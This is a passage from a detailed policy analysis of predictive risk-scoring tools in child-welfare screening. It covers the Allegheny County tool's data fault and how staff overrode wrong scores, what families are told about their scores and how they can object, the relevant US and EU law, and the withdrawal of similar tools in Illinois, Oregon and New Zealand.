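Most of the errors were small, but they also affected the "mandatory" flag, the forerunner of today's high-risk notice. The tool was supposed to attach this flag to any referral with a removal score of 18 or more, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged referral. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had the flag, 1,958 (69 percent) didn't get it, and another 41 got it by mistake. The county's 2019 evaluation was measuring the effect of a faulty tool for most of the period it covered after launch.

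De-Arteaga and colleagues report how often staff investigated cases with different scores on the screen:

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| One of the lowest scores | About 30% |
| 11 to 15, and the correct score was the same or lower | About 30% |
| 11 to 15, and the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| A mandatory flag | 66% |
| A mandatory flag, by mistake | 57% |

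Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff were about twice as likely to investigate when the correct score was higher, so they were not simply following the displayed number. They also investigated about 30 percent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the cases whose correct scores were that low. Staff investigated referrals that should have had a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

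This is good evidence that staff didn't follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they spotted mistakes, because a screener who read the records without looking at the score would have produced much the same pattern.

Fogliato and colleagues found that after the launch, the investigation rate rose from 65 to 77 percent among referrals that qualified for a flag and fell from 61 to 49 percent among the rest. But most of the flags never appeared, so they can't explain much of the rise. The researchers point out that the displayed scores were usually still fairly high, and suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history. The county also introduced a new rule about visiting families with repeated referrals along with the tool, which may also explain the rise.

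The fault also didn't strike at random. Because it turned records into zeros, it probably lowered scores most for families with long histories. To allow for some of this, Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the correct score, the type of allegation, the screener and the month. In simplified form, their regression for referrals after the launch is:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = … + 0.53 × TooLow + 0.17 × TooHigh + 0.72 × WrongFlag − 0.22 × MissingFlag

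Here *p* is the chance of an investigation, each label is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, and the dots stand for the adjustments. A value of 0.53 multiplies the odds of an investigation by e^0.53, or 1.7. Staff were therefore more likely to investigate a family when the score they saw understated its risk, the reverse of what automation bias would produce. Those investigations were also more likely to lead to services or a reopened case, which suggests that the families needed more help than even the correct score indicated. The wrong score may still have influenced staff, who might have investigated even more of these families if they had seen the correct one.

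Flags shown by mistake may have misled staff. When the screen both overstated the risk and added a wrong flag, the odds of an investigation were 2.4 times as high (a combined effect of about 0.9 in log-odds). Investigations of wrongly flagged families also seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. These results are consistent with errors of commission, in which the flag made a referral harder to close and staff sent investigators to families who didn't need them.

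Fogliato and colleagues call this only a slight tendency. It rests on 41 referrals, so the 57 percent in the table has a margin of error of about 15 points, and neither result met their strict threshold for statistical significance. For parents, though, this is the error that matters most, and it appeared where the software required extra work to disagree.

The fault was also unusually easy to work around because the correct records were still in the county's data system, and many screeners had learned to read them before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether screeners hired since the tool was introduced would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) finds that Allegheny's senior screeners persistently send more referrals for investigation than junior ones, so staff turnover could change decisions even if the tool stayed the same.

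A worker is much less likely to catch an error in the records themselves. If the county's files confused the hungry boy's uncle with another man of the same name, the model and the screener would rely on the same mistake. Staff made up for many wrong scores one case at a time, but the fault that produced them lasted more than a year.

### What teams said in Douglas County

The Allegheny logs record what staff decided but not why. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used a rarer source, word-for-word transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, recorded soon after the county introduced its tool. The teams discussed 207 referrals and spent about 12 minutes on each. Because the county was running its randomised trial, only some teams could see the score. The county told those teams to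 review the family's history and the new report and reach a view before opening the tool.

Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in between. One team that couldn't decide about a complicated referral turned to the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, so a team could have agreed that, say, a 10 percent chance was enough to investigate, but no team in the transcripts did. The predicted chances differ only moderately in the middle of the scale, so the tool was least useful for some of the referrals where teams most wanted help.

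Workers treated a score that matched the team's view as confirmation and moved on, but when the score differed, they usually explained why the model must be wrong. They said that it gave too much weight to old events or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it had no information about the family's present circumstances. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 after a worker argued that the boy wasn't malnourished, had soap to wash with, and had eventually got home from school.

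Many of these objections were sound. The model didn't use the new report, so it couldn't account for a fresh injury or a parent who had started drinking after a recent divorce. In four cases, teams closed referrals because the family was already in touch with social workers or had a referral to a counsellor. Other objections were guesses, as when workers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the Douglas model didn't use them.

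Eiermann and colleagues never saw a worker question a score that matched the team's opinion. But if a model's reliance on old records is a reason to doubt a high score of 19, it is also a reason to doubt a low score of 2. Workers who raise this objection only against scores they disagree with are defending their first opinion, and that may not protect the family.

Only two decisions changed after a team saw a high score. In one, a score of 16 led the team to reconsider a report of physical abuse because nobody could rule out a worrying cause for the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a worker to alert colleagues, who already had an open referral about the child, to a new allegation of sexual abuse. Both changes brought more scrutiny, and Eiermann and colleagues report no case in which a team left a family alone because of a low score.

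They also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but the test was imprecise. Its margin of error is wide enough that the odds of an investigation could be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Still, the transcripts help explain a pattern that the Centre for Social Data Analytics had found before the launch, when the county was closing a large proportion of the referrals about its highest-scoring children. Staff who have reasons for closing such a referral may still act on them after seeing the score.

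The Douglas teams may have been more stubborn because they opened the tool after forming a view, which they then defended. In the other Colorado trial, teams opened it before their main discussion, and Grimon and Mills think this freed them to concentrate on what was new. Asking people to decide before they see a recommendation is one proposed remedy for automation bias, but Fogliato and colleagues note that tests of such remedies have had mixed results.

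The Douglas County workers knew researchers were recording them, and the county has since updated its model and changed how its teams meet. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of how people debate a new tool's scores than of how they use them after several years.

### Working with a number nobody has explained

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, where staff had used the county's tool for about five years. Despite their training, the screeners didn't know which records the tool used or how it weighed them. Some ran the tool again with slightly different information to see how the score changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises some of the study's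 findings in its 2024 review of research.

Rerunning the tool is a reasonable experiment, but it can mislead workers when the model has many overlapping inputs. According to the county's review, workers' conclusions about the tool were not always accurate. The Douglas workers had three hours of training that skipped the technical details, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

Kawakami and colleagues found that staff decided how far to rely on the score partly by considering what information they had about a family that the model lacked, and how its abilities compared with their own. Staff also saw that the tool predicts removal over two years, while a screener has to decide whether a child needs a visit now.

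According to the county's review, some screeners also felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, and they thought managers discounted their feedback. Supervisors had little time for each decision. Kawakami and colleagues watched two of them make 14 decisions in a total of an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. If a county tracked how often supervisors overrode the score, without checking whether the overrides were right, it would give them another reason to agree with the score.

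*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of another child-welfare setting, similarly argues that time limits and scarce resources in the worker's organisation affect how people use such tools. It also argues that most research on the subject comes from laboratory experiments, which miss these pressures.

Showing staff the reasons for each score could help them catch errors, and it is most useful when they still have the time and means to check those reasons. If the Allegheny tool had displayed its inputs, a screener might have noticed that they showed no history for a family with a thick file, and the county might have found the fault sooner. But Fogliato and colleagues warn that staff might also have trusted the displayed summary and stopped opening the original records, which had allowed them to work around the fault.

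### Overrides that correct errors and overrides that add them

Agencies publish little about how often staff override the scores. An early study by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, which the county's review summarises, found that supervisors closed about a quarter of the referrals with a mandatory flag. Figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues, based on a different sample, imply that the share was about a third. In the early study, screeners also rated each referral for risk and for how severe the threat to the child was, and their decisions followed these ratings more closely than the tool's score.

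The county wrote in its 2024 review that supervisors "regularly" override both the high-risk and low-risk defaults, but the only rate it gave is the early one. Newer figures would be useful because the county has broadened the low-risk notice. It now covers scores up to 12 if every child is at least seven, whereas it used to cover scores up to 10 and only if every child was at least 12.

In other places, the score sets no default for workers to override. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams used the score for 4,424 of 12,243 referrals, partly because afternoon teams had no access to it.

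A precise override rate still wouldn't show whether overrides protect anyone. In the county's tests of the second version, about 48 of every 100 referrals with a high-risk notice led to a removal after an investigation. Suppose supervisors close 25 of those 100, an override rate of 25 percent. About 12 of the 25 would have led to a removal if supervisors chose at random, but none would have if supervisors could tell perfectly which families a court would leave together.

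Whether an override is a correction depends on what would happen to the child without a visit:

| Override | Child would be safe | Child is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Staff close a high-scoring referral | Spares the family a needless investigation | Leaves the child without help |
| Staff investigate a low-scoring referral | Adds a needless investigation | Finds a child the score missed |

An agency sees only the outcome of the decision it made, a problem known as selective labels. It never learns what a visit would have found in a referral it closed, or how a child it investigated would have fared without a visit.

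To evaluate overrides better, the agency would need to log the score on the screen, the default, the screener's recommendation, and the supervisor's decision and reasons, all before anyone knows the outcome. It could then link this log to records it doesn't control, such as those of hospital visits. But supervisors presumably override the score in cases that differ from the rest, so simply comparing outcomes would be misleading.

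Random assignment could solve this problem. The agency could investigate a random share of the referrals that supervisors want to close, but that would impose visits on families whom the staff had judged safe. Randomly assigning referrals to supervisors who already differ in how often they override the scores would be less intrusive. If families assigned to frequent overriders had fewer investigations than other families, and their children came to no more harm, the extra overrides would mostly be corrections of the scores' errors.

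The closest evidence is an uncertain finding from the Colorado trial. Among children with a score of 20 whose referrals were closed, those whose teams could see the score came to less harm.

### Protection or a way back for bias?

Cheng and colleagues make the best-known case for overrides as a safeguard. They found that the gap between Black and White families was much smaller under Allegheny's workers than it would have been under the score alone. One worker told them that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", but a family with a similar history may not get a screener who agrees.

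The overall gap can be smaller even if workers treat Black and White families differently. Fogliato and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the score and the type of allegation, the odds of an investigation were about 1.5 times as high if a referral included a Black child. This disparity did not change noticeably when the tool was launched.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 60 of 100 families in Group A have high scores, compared with 20 of 100 in Group B. A rule that investigates every high score and nobody else produces a gap of 40 percentage points. Now suppose workers are harsher on Group A at every score:

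| | High scores investigated | Low scores investigated | All families investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% of 60 | 40% of 40 | 58 |
| Group B | 60% of 20 | 30% of 80 | 36 |

The gap falls from 40 points to 22, although a Group A family is 10 points more likely to be investigated than a Group B family with the same kind of score. The workers narrow the gap because they give the score only moderate weight, while a fixed cutoff turns every difference in scores into a difference in treatment. So the narrower gap in Allegheny doesn't prove that staff corrected a bias in the tool. The difference at equal scores doesn't prove that staff were biased either, since callers may have told them things the data omit. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear sign that staff followed the score more readily for one race than for the other.

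Some evidence also supports tighter defaults. In Allegheny, the racial gap in investigations shrank most among high-risk referrals, where staff have the least freedom to ignore the tool. Grimon and Mills suggest that a score may displace stereotypes that workers use when they have no outside benchmark. Haim and Vaithianathan report that following the score would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model only predicted removals, while the staff had to decide whether a new allegation met the legal standard for an investigation.

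The faulty scores are the best reason to let staff override the tool. If Allegheny had followed its software automatically, it would have closed referrals about many children who staff recognised were in danger. There is much less evidence that overrides protect parents from scores that are too high. Both reversals in Douglas County added scrutiny, and Allegheny's wrong flags probably did the same.

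The incentives also point in that direction. Haim and Vaithianathan note that an agency can expect bad publicity and political pressure if it fails to prevent a tragedy, whereas a needless investigation mainly burdens the family. Allegheny's mandatory flag during the fault added to this imbalance because it made high-scoring referrals harder to close but did not discourage investigations of low-scoring ones. The county now also makes closure the default for low-risk referrals, though supervisors can override it. This may protect some parents better, but it could also make staff less likely to act when a score is too low, as it was for more than half of the referrals during the fault.

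## What families are told and how they can object

There is little evidence that staff protect parents from scores that are too high. Parents could notice some of these mistakes themselves. A mother knows, for example, whether the man in the jail records is her children's uncle. But she can contest the judgment in practice only if she has notice of it, the reasons for it, access to the data behind it, a way to correct errors, a reviewer independent of the people who made it, and a remedy if she is right.

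### Six steps for one family

If the screener closes the teacher's report, the mother in the invented referral may never learn that anybody made it. If an investigator visits, the agency must tell her what the report alleges, because states must have such a rule to receive federal child-abuse grants. The rule doesn't cover the score, and the investigator couldn't tell her about it anyway, because the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) withholds scores from investigators and caseworkers.

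In April 2022, the Associated Press reported that families and their lawyers weren't allowed to know the scores. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, said some clients had asked whether the system was watching them because they used public assistance, and she couldn't answer. Family courts there close their hearings and seal their records, so the reporters couldn't identify first-hand any family the tool had flagged for a mandatory investigation. Sealed records protect children's privacy but make it hard for outsiders to find mistakes.

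The county could fairly easily give reasons for a score. The model adds up weighted facts, so staff could list the facts that most raised the baby's probability of removal and recalculate it without any that were wrong. Suppose the model gave her a 30 percent chance of removal, partly because it counted a jail record that belongs to another man. The record has a weight of 0.41, which multiplies the odds by e^0.41, or about 1.5. Without it, the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.29, and the chance falls from 30 to 22 percent. The county would have to explain that a fact with a large weight may not cause danger, but even a plain list would let the mother spot a false record.

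Giving her the underlying data is harder because some of it concerns other people. If a relative had been treated for addiction, a full explanation could expose his medical history. If the children's father were violent, he could learn from it that their mother had asked for help. The county could avoid much of this by showing adults only their own records and letting an independent reviewer check the rest.

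Even with access, the mother could correct only false records, and the model would still count accurate old ones permanently. False records are a real possibility. The ACLU audit cites decades of systematic errors in Colorado's public-benefits database, which supplies data to a similar tool there.

Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny's DHS, told the Associated Press that a case that reaches court has a judge and lawyers on both sides. This independent review comes too late to prevent the visit, and the judge decides whether the child needs protection, not whether the county scored the family correctly. Frank recalled that one judge demanded to know a family's score and the county resisted.

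Allegheny County's public description of the tool mentions no procedure for learning a score or appealing it. An appeal before a visit could delay help and warn a violent parent, and no remedy can undo a visit once it has happened. The county could still review a score afterwards, correct the records and stop a mistaken referral from raising the family's future scores, which can happen because the model counts recent referrals.

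### The county's reasons for secrecy

The county has a good reason to keep the score from investigators. An investigator who knew that the baby had scored 18 might see an untidy kitchen as a sign of neglect, and removing the baby on those grounds would then seem to confirm the score. When the county resisted the judge's demand, it similarly said that it didn't want the number to influence the case.

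But this only justifies keeping the score from certain people at certain times, not from the mother after the investigation has ended. Her lawyer might also want to use it in court to argue that the agency investigated a weak allegation because of old records. A judge could allow this at the mother's request without treating the score as evidence of what happened at home.

Secrecy can also leave parents unable to respond if a score is disclosed. Frank told the Associated Press that around 2018 she heard a social worker discuss a mother's score in court, in a case that ended in foster care. County officials said they couldn't imagine how that could happen. The account is one lawyer's recollection, and it is hard to check because the records are sealed.

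Dalton objects that telling parents could discourage them from seeking services they need. This is a serious concern, but Frank's clients already suspected that using services had counted against them. If parents would avoid services once they knew how the county used records of those services, the county is relying on their ignorance. It could reduce the problem by removing those records from the model, and the ACLU's tests suggest that this would lower its accuracy only slightly.

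Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, was torn about sharing scores with parents because the tool is complex. But the county lets screeners act on the scores without fully understanding the model, so complexity alone is a weak reason to tell parents nothing. People can also discuss a model without learning its mathematics. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) combined interviews with a display that let people examine the data and predictions, and found that participants could explain in detail what they considered fair.

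Other agencies had different policies in 2022. Douglas County, Colorado, said it would share scores with families who asked, and Larimer County planned to share them if it adopted its tool after testing. Thad Paul, a manager in Larimer, called it "unethical not to share the score with families". Oregon didn't share scores from its statewide tool. Comparing these places could show whether disclosure keeps parents away from services, but neither Colorado county appears to have published such a comparison.

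In its 2024 review of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services called transparency "the most important principle" in introducing any technology and promised to keep the public informed about its algorithms. The county has published far more about its model than most agencies have about theirs, but parents cannot learn their own child's score from what it has published.

### What affected families asked for

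For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops to ask 83 people, including families involved in the child-welfare system, agency staff and service providers, what they thought of these tools. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from their distrust of the existing system. The researchers, who included the AFST developers Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, recommended greater transparency and better communication.

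Better communication may be difficult. In *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, a talk about the workshops, Chouldechova (2020) reported that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they heard a threat when the message told a mother that mothers like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, and a bigger threat when the chance was 4 in 5. They were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool in this context.

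People who dislike hearing about a tool may be objecting to its use. If an agency kept quiet to avoid that reaction, it would only stop them from voicing the objection.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues worked independently of any agency and asked whether agencies should use these models at all (*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, 2022). They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents with personal experience of the system, 20 had worked or trained in child welfare, and some were both. Most participants were Black or Latina women living in New York or California. The group included one former foster youth and one adoptee but nobody under 18, so we learn little about what the children being scored would want.

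One mother said that after she called a domestic-violence hotline, the agency investigated her and removed her child. She feared that parents would now have to "fight this computer system" as well as the agency. Another participant said it was unfair to judge her as a parent by her neighbourhood. Caseworkers worried that they would get the blame if they disagreed with a score and a child died.

Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six didn't trust child-welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one did. Stapleton and colleagues report that the workshops barely changed people's views, but their appendix lists 19 people as moving from neutral to disagreement on the question about outcomes. If both counts of 19 are right, most or all of the opposition on that question emerged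 during the workshops. People may have learned how the tools work, or the discussion may have swayed them. Their distrust of agencies didn't change, so that finding is more secure.

Besides explanations, the participants wanted strict rules against reusing data and models for new purposes, regular checks for racial bias, and a say for families in what agencies adopt. Some suggested using the data to assess the agencies themselves. One participant, who ran a private child-welfare agency, argued that if a family had six past cases, the system had failed to help it six times. Others wanted data that would help parents disprove an agency's false claims, or an algorithm to show teachers and other mandated reporters when another service would be better than a hotline call. In the boy's case, the teacher might then have put his mother in touch with a food bank.

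Parents and workers disagreed about whether to reform or abolish the child-welfare system. In one workshop, all four participants were child-welfare workers who favoured abolishing it. Several parents who were very critical of the system preferred to shrink and reform it. One parent wanted to reform the agency but abolish predictive models, while two of the workers who favoured abolition still saw a place for the models.

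Allegheny's DHS replied in its 2024 review that the participants' concerns "did not appear justified". It pointed out that they hadn't seen the evidence of smaller racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about child welfare in general. Both points are fair, and the participants were a small, self-selected group from many places. But they also asked for rules on data use and a say in whether a tool is adopted, and evidence of smaller racial gaps doesn't address those requests.

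### Hello Baby lets parents refuse

Allegheny County gives parents more choice in Hello Baby, its voluntary programme for families with new babies, which launched fully in September 2020. The programme also uses a predictive risk model, which estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal before age three. The county uses the result to decide how much help to offer.

Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) explains how parents can opt out. They receive a postcard in the hospital and another at home, and they have two weeks to refuse before the county runs the model. They can also opt out online or by phone. The county expected to score most families four to six weeks after the birth. The county says parents with an open child-welfare case can opt out too, without any effect on the case.

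| | AFST | Hello Baby |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before scoring | None | Information at the hospital and postcards |
| Refusing the score | Not possible | By postcard, online or by phone |
| Effect of a high score | May make an investigation the default | An offer of help, which parents can decline |
| If the score is too low | Staff may miss the danger | Parents can still ask for help |

A family in Hello Baby can therefore deal with many errors without seeing its score. Families with scores in the top 20 percent go on lists for outreach staff (Allegheny County DHS, 2023). The county planned to offer the most intensive help to about 5 percent of families, or 650 a year. These families would work with a social worker and a family engagement specialist, who can help with anything from nappies and food to preventing an eviction.

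Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, tested the model on 13,155 births not used to build it. About 20 percent of the children in the top 5 percent were later removed from home, and they made up 54 percent of all removals. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) The other 80 percent of the top group were not removed, an error rate that would be alarming if every high score led to an investigation but is much easier to accept for an offer of help.

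The developers left health records out of the Hello Baby model because the county has them only for people who use publicly funded care. The AFST uses behavioural health records, even though its scores have more serious consequences.

Under the opt-out, silence counts as agreement. A mother recovering from childbirth may not read the postcard, and a family that has moved may never receive it. TalkPoverty (2019), which was critical of the plan, quoted Putnam-Hornstein as calling the process "truly voluntary from start to finish". That describes the services fairly but is generous about the scoring, which needs no active agreement. The county doesn't appear to have published how many parents opt out. A very low number could mean that parents approve or that they never noticed the choice, so the county would also need to ask a sample of parents whether they remember it.

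Parents may not fully understand what they are agreeing to, either. In a script from Allegheny County DHS (2020), outreach staff say that the model shows how likely a family is to have "future involvement" with the child-welfare system. That phrase is much gentler than what the model predicts, which is court-ordered removal. The workshops suggest why staff might prefer it, but a parent deciding whether to refuse would probably want to know the actual prediction.

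Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* page describes the program as "unaffiliated with child protective services." The county has promised not to keep the scores, show them to child-welfare staff or use them for any child-welfare purpose. NCCPR doubts that this separation will last, because the same department runs both services. A public promise is better than none, but a policy would be easier for a later director to change than a law.

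Accepting help also carries some risk. The county concedes in its answers to parents that working with service providers could "possibly" make a report to child protection more likely, because the professionals who visit must report suspected maltreatment. Vaithianathan and colleagues consider it unlikely that offering a family unneeded services would harm them. That is probably true for most families, but a mistaken report by a well-meaning visitor would harm the family reported.

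A hotline can't safely copy the opt-out, but the county could tell parents about the score afterwards, explain it and set binding limits on its reuse.

### What the law requires

US constitutional law protects parents better against the removal of a child than against a screening score. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away a person's liberty without due process, and that liberty includes a parent's relationship with a child. To decide what process is due, courts usually apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake (and how much extra safeguards would reduce it), and the government's interest, including its costs. A parent who faces losing a child has a very strong claim to a hearing.

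A mother has a much weaker claim when staff only decide to investigate. In *Watterson v. Page* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the right to family integrity doesn't include a right to be free from child-abuse investigations. If she wants to challenge her score, she must therefore first show that she lost something the Constitution protects because of it.

Pennsylvania parents can refuse a home inspection by a child-welfare agency unless the agency has a court order. In *Interest of Y.W.-B.* (2021), the state's Supreme Court held that the agency needs probable cause to get that order, which means giving the judge evidence about that family. This right applies whether or not software was involved, but it helps only parents who know they can refuse.

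Courts have considered secret scores outside child welfare. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a secret commercial risk formula at sentencing, as long as it didn't determine the sentence and came with warnings about its limits. In 2017, a federal judge in Houston allowed teachers to pursue a due-process claim because they couldn't check the scores that put their jobs at risk. These cases suggest that secrecy is easier to challenge when a score weighs heavily in a decision about something the law protects. The AFST is advisory, which makes such a challenge harder.

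To receive federal child-abuse grants, states must also let people appeal an official finding of abuse or neglect. This right covers the investigator's conclusion, but not the screening score or the decision to investigate.

The federal government's rules on "high-impact" AI, set out in a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, come closer to the six steps. They apply when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The memorandum requires testing, monitoring, human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal, and it gave agencies a year to comply. A tool that only advises could qualify if staff relied on it heavily enough. But the rules bind federal agencies, not the states and counties that run hotlines. The federal government could require similar safeguards as a condition of its grants for predictive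 tools.

European law shows what other rules might do, though it doesn't protect families in Pittsburgh. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly. National law can authorise exceptions with suitable safeguards. Read literally, Article 22 doesn't cover a score that a worker considers alongside other evidence.

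The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023 with its ruling on the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding how to treat someone. On this reasoning, a score of 12 that the screener may ignore would probably fall outside Article 22. A high-risk notice that makes investigation the default is more likely to fall within it, but Allegheny's supervisors override many of these notices, which would help the county's defence.

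Other GDPR rights don't depend on whether a decision is automated. European parents can generally learn what data an organisation holds about them and have errors corrected, even if the organisation uses the data only to advise its staff. National laws may restrict these rights, for example to protect a child or an investigation, but the state has to justify withholding the data.

The EU AI Act deals with advisory tools more directly. When a high-risk system on the Act's list makes or helps make decisions about people, the organisation using it must generally tell them. They can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk rules if they only do preparatory work, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as a family risk score does.

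The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems doesn't mention child-protection screening, so an agency could argue that its hotline tool isn't covered. The list does include systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, and certain systems used by police and courts. The European Commission's 2025 guidance on what counts as AI also excludes some uses of logistic regression, the method behind the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), so an agency with a similar tool might also argue that it isn't AI under the Act.

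Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list, so they probably don't bind agencies yet. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Hello Baby would fit the list better than the AFST because it sorts families for public services. A European county that copied both models might have a clearer duty to explain its decisions to parents it had offered help than to parents it had investigated.

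## Tools that agencies stopped using

Parents who can't see a score will find it hard to get a faulty tool withdrawn. Agencies have still abandoned several tools, usually after objections from officials, their own staff, reporters or researchers. The reasons included deaths that a tool had failed to predict and a minister's handwritten objection, but some agencies never gave a clear reason.

### Illinois: thousands of alarms and missed deaths

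After someone called the Illinois state hotline to allege abuse, a model called Rapid Safety Feedback scored the child's risk of death or severe injury within two years on a scale from 1 to 100. Two Florida organisations, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology, supplied the tool.

Reporters at the Chicago Tribune obtained the ratings under public records law. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) reproduces part of their story. More than 4,100 children had a rating of at least 90 percent, and 369, all under nine, had a rating of 100 percent. The alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. Yet Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old girl who died in April 2017 after at least ten abuse investigations, had no high-risk score. In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting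 much" (Associated Press, 2017).

The ratings can't have been real probabilities, because at least 3,690 of those 4,100 children would then have died or suffered severe injury within two years. Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death and severe maltreatment, and conceded that the wording on the state's screens was "confusing". It also blamed errors in the state's data, which could explain the missed death, since ten investigations should raise the score in any model that uses a family's history.

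Even a good model would produce many false alarms and miss some deaths, because such severe harm is rare. Suppose 150 of 150,000 children will die or suffer severe injury, and a model flags 4,500 children, including 75 of the 150. It has found about 17 times as many of them as random selection would. But it has missed half of them, and 59 of every 60 flags are false. To judge the Illinois model, the state needed to know what share of all the severely harmed children the model had flagged. Neither Walker's explanation nor Eckerd's reply includes that figure.

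The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* (2018) criticised how staff had responded to the scores. It reported that the department sent some families with 99 percent ratings to private agencies whose contracts didn't let them refuse a case. The inspector general argued that such a rating, whatever its statistical merit, should have made staff ask whether the child needed more services or a court's protection.

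Walker also had a political reason to drop the tool. The Chronicle of Social Change reports that her predecessor had awarded the contract without competitive bidding and resigned amid controversy. Instead of using the scores, the department planned to improve how it linked investigations. It also considered asking for a law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations. Those records might help staff notice a child like Semaj, but they would also keep cleared families in the files.

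A later study, *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022), gives better evidence about the tool than the individual deaths do. It evaluates the whole process in one state, including the extra reviews and staff coaching that a high score triggered. It compares high-risk children whose cases got this attention with high-risk children who received the usual service. The odds of severe maltreatment within a year were 1.05 times as high with the process, so it brought no visible benefit. Illinois lost little by ending the process if it worked no better there.

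### Oregon: a withdrawal with two explanations

Oregon's Department of Human Services modelled its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny County's and introduced it in December 2018. According to the department, each child received two scores from 1 to 4, one for the chance of removal within two years if staff investigated and the other for the chance of a later investigation if they didn't. The model used only child-protection records, which excluded a parent's jail or clinic records.

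Oregon also tried to correct for racial bias by setting different cutoffs for different racial and ethnic groups so that their error rates would be more equal. Suppose a score of 4 required a 40 percent risk in one group and a 30 percent risk in another. Safe children in both groups might then be equally likely to get a 4, but two children with the same 35 percent risk would get different scores because of their race.

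In May 2022, weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial gaps in Allegheny's scores, Oregon told its staff that it would drop its own screening tool at the end of June. The stated aim was to reduce disparities in investigations, according to *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022). But Jake Sunderland, the spokesman for the state's Department of Human Services, wouldn't describe any disparity that had influenced the decision. In *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use* (Willamette Week, 2022), he denied that press coverage or biased results were the reason. He said the score couldn't be part of Structured Decision Making, the manual screening form the state was adopting.

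The dates partly support him, because Oregon DHS had been working on the new form since 2020. But outside pressure had also begun before the Associated Press story. In *Oregon Safety at Screening aggregate data*, the reporter Feathers (2021) had asked the state for average scores by race and disability, and Senator Ron Wyden said he had long been concerned about the state's algorithms. The claim that the form and the score were incompatible isn't fully convincing either, since a screener could use both.

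Concern about equity therefore probably played some part, but Oregon published no evidence that its tool had harmed families. In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) write that Illinois and Oregon shut down their tools because audits had found worse outcomes and racial bias. That claim goes beyond the evidence for Oregon and doesn't fit Illinois, where the complaints were about false alarms and missed deaths.

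### New Zealand: a study that never began

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wanted to know whether a model could identify newborns who would later be maltreated. In an earlier test on past records, the model's accuracy was "fair, approaching good", according to ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand. RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) reports that officials next proposed to test it by scoring all 60,000 children born in a year and observing them for two years.

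The social development minister, Anne Tolley, wrote on the briefing papers, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". She feared that officials would rate babies as in danger and then watch to see whether anyone hurt them. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin write in *Governing by the Algorithm* (2022) that the ministry had not intended this. Tolley had the ministry withdraw its application to an ethics committee, which it had wanted heard in secret. The Otago Daily Times' *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* reports that the public learned of this only in July 2015. The Children's Commissioner told RNZ he didn't believe the study would have got past an ethics committee.

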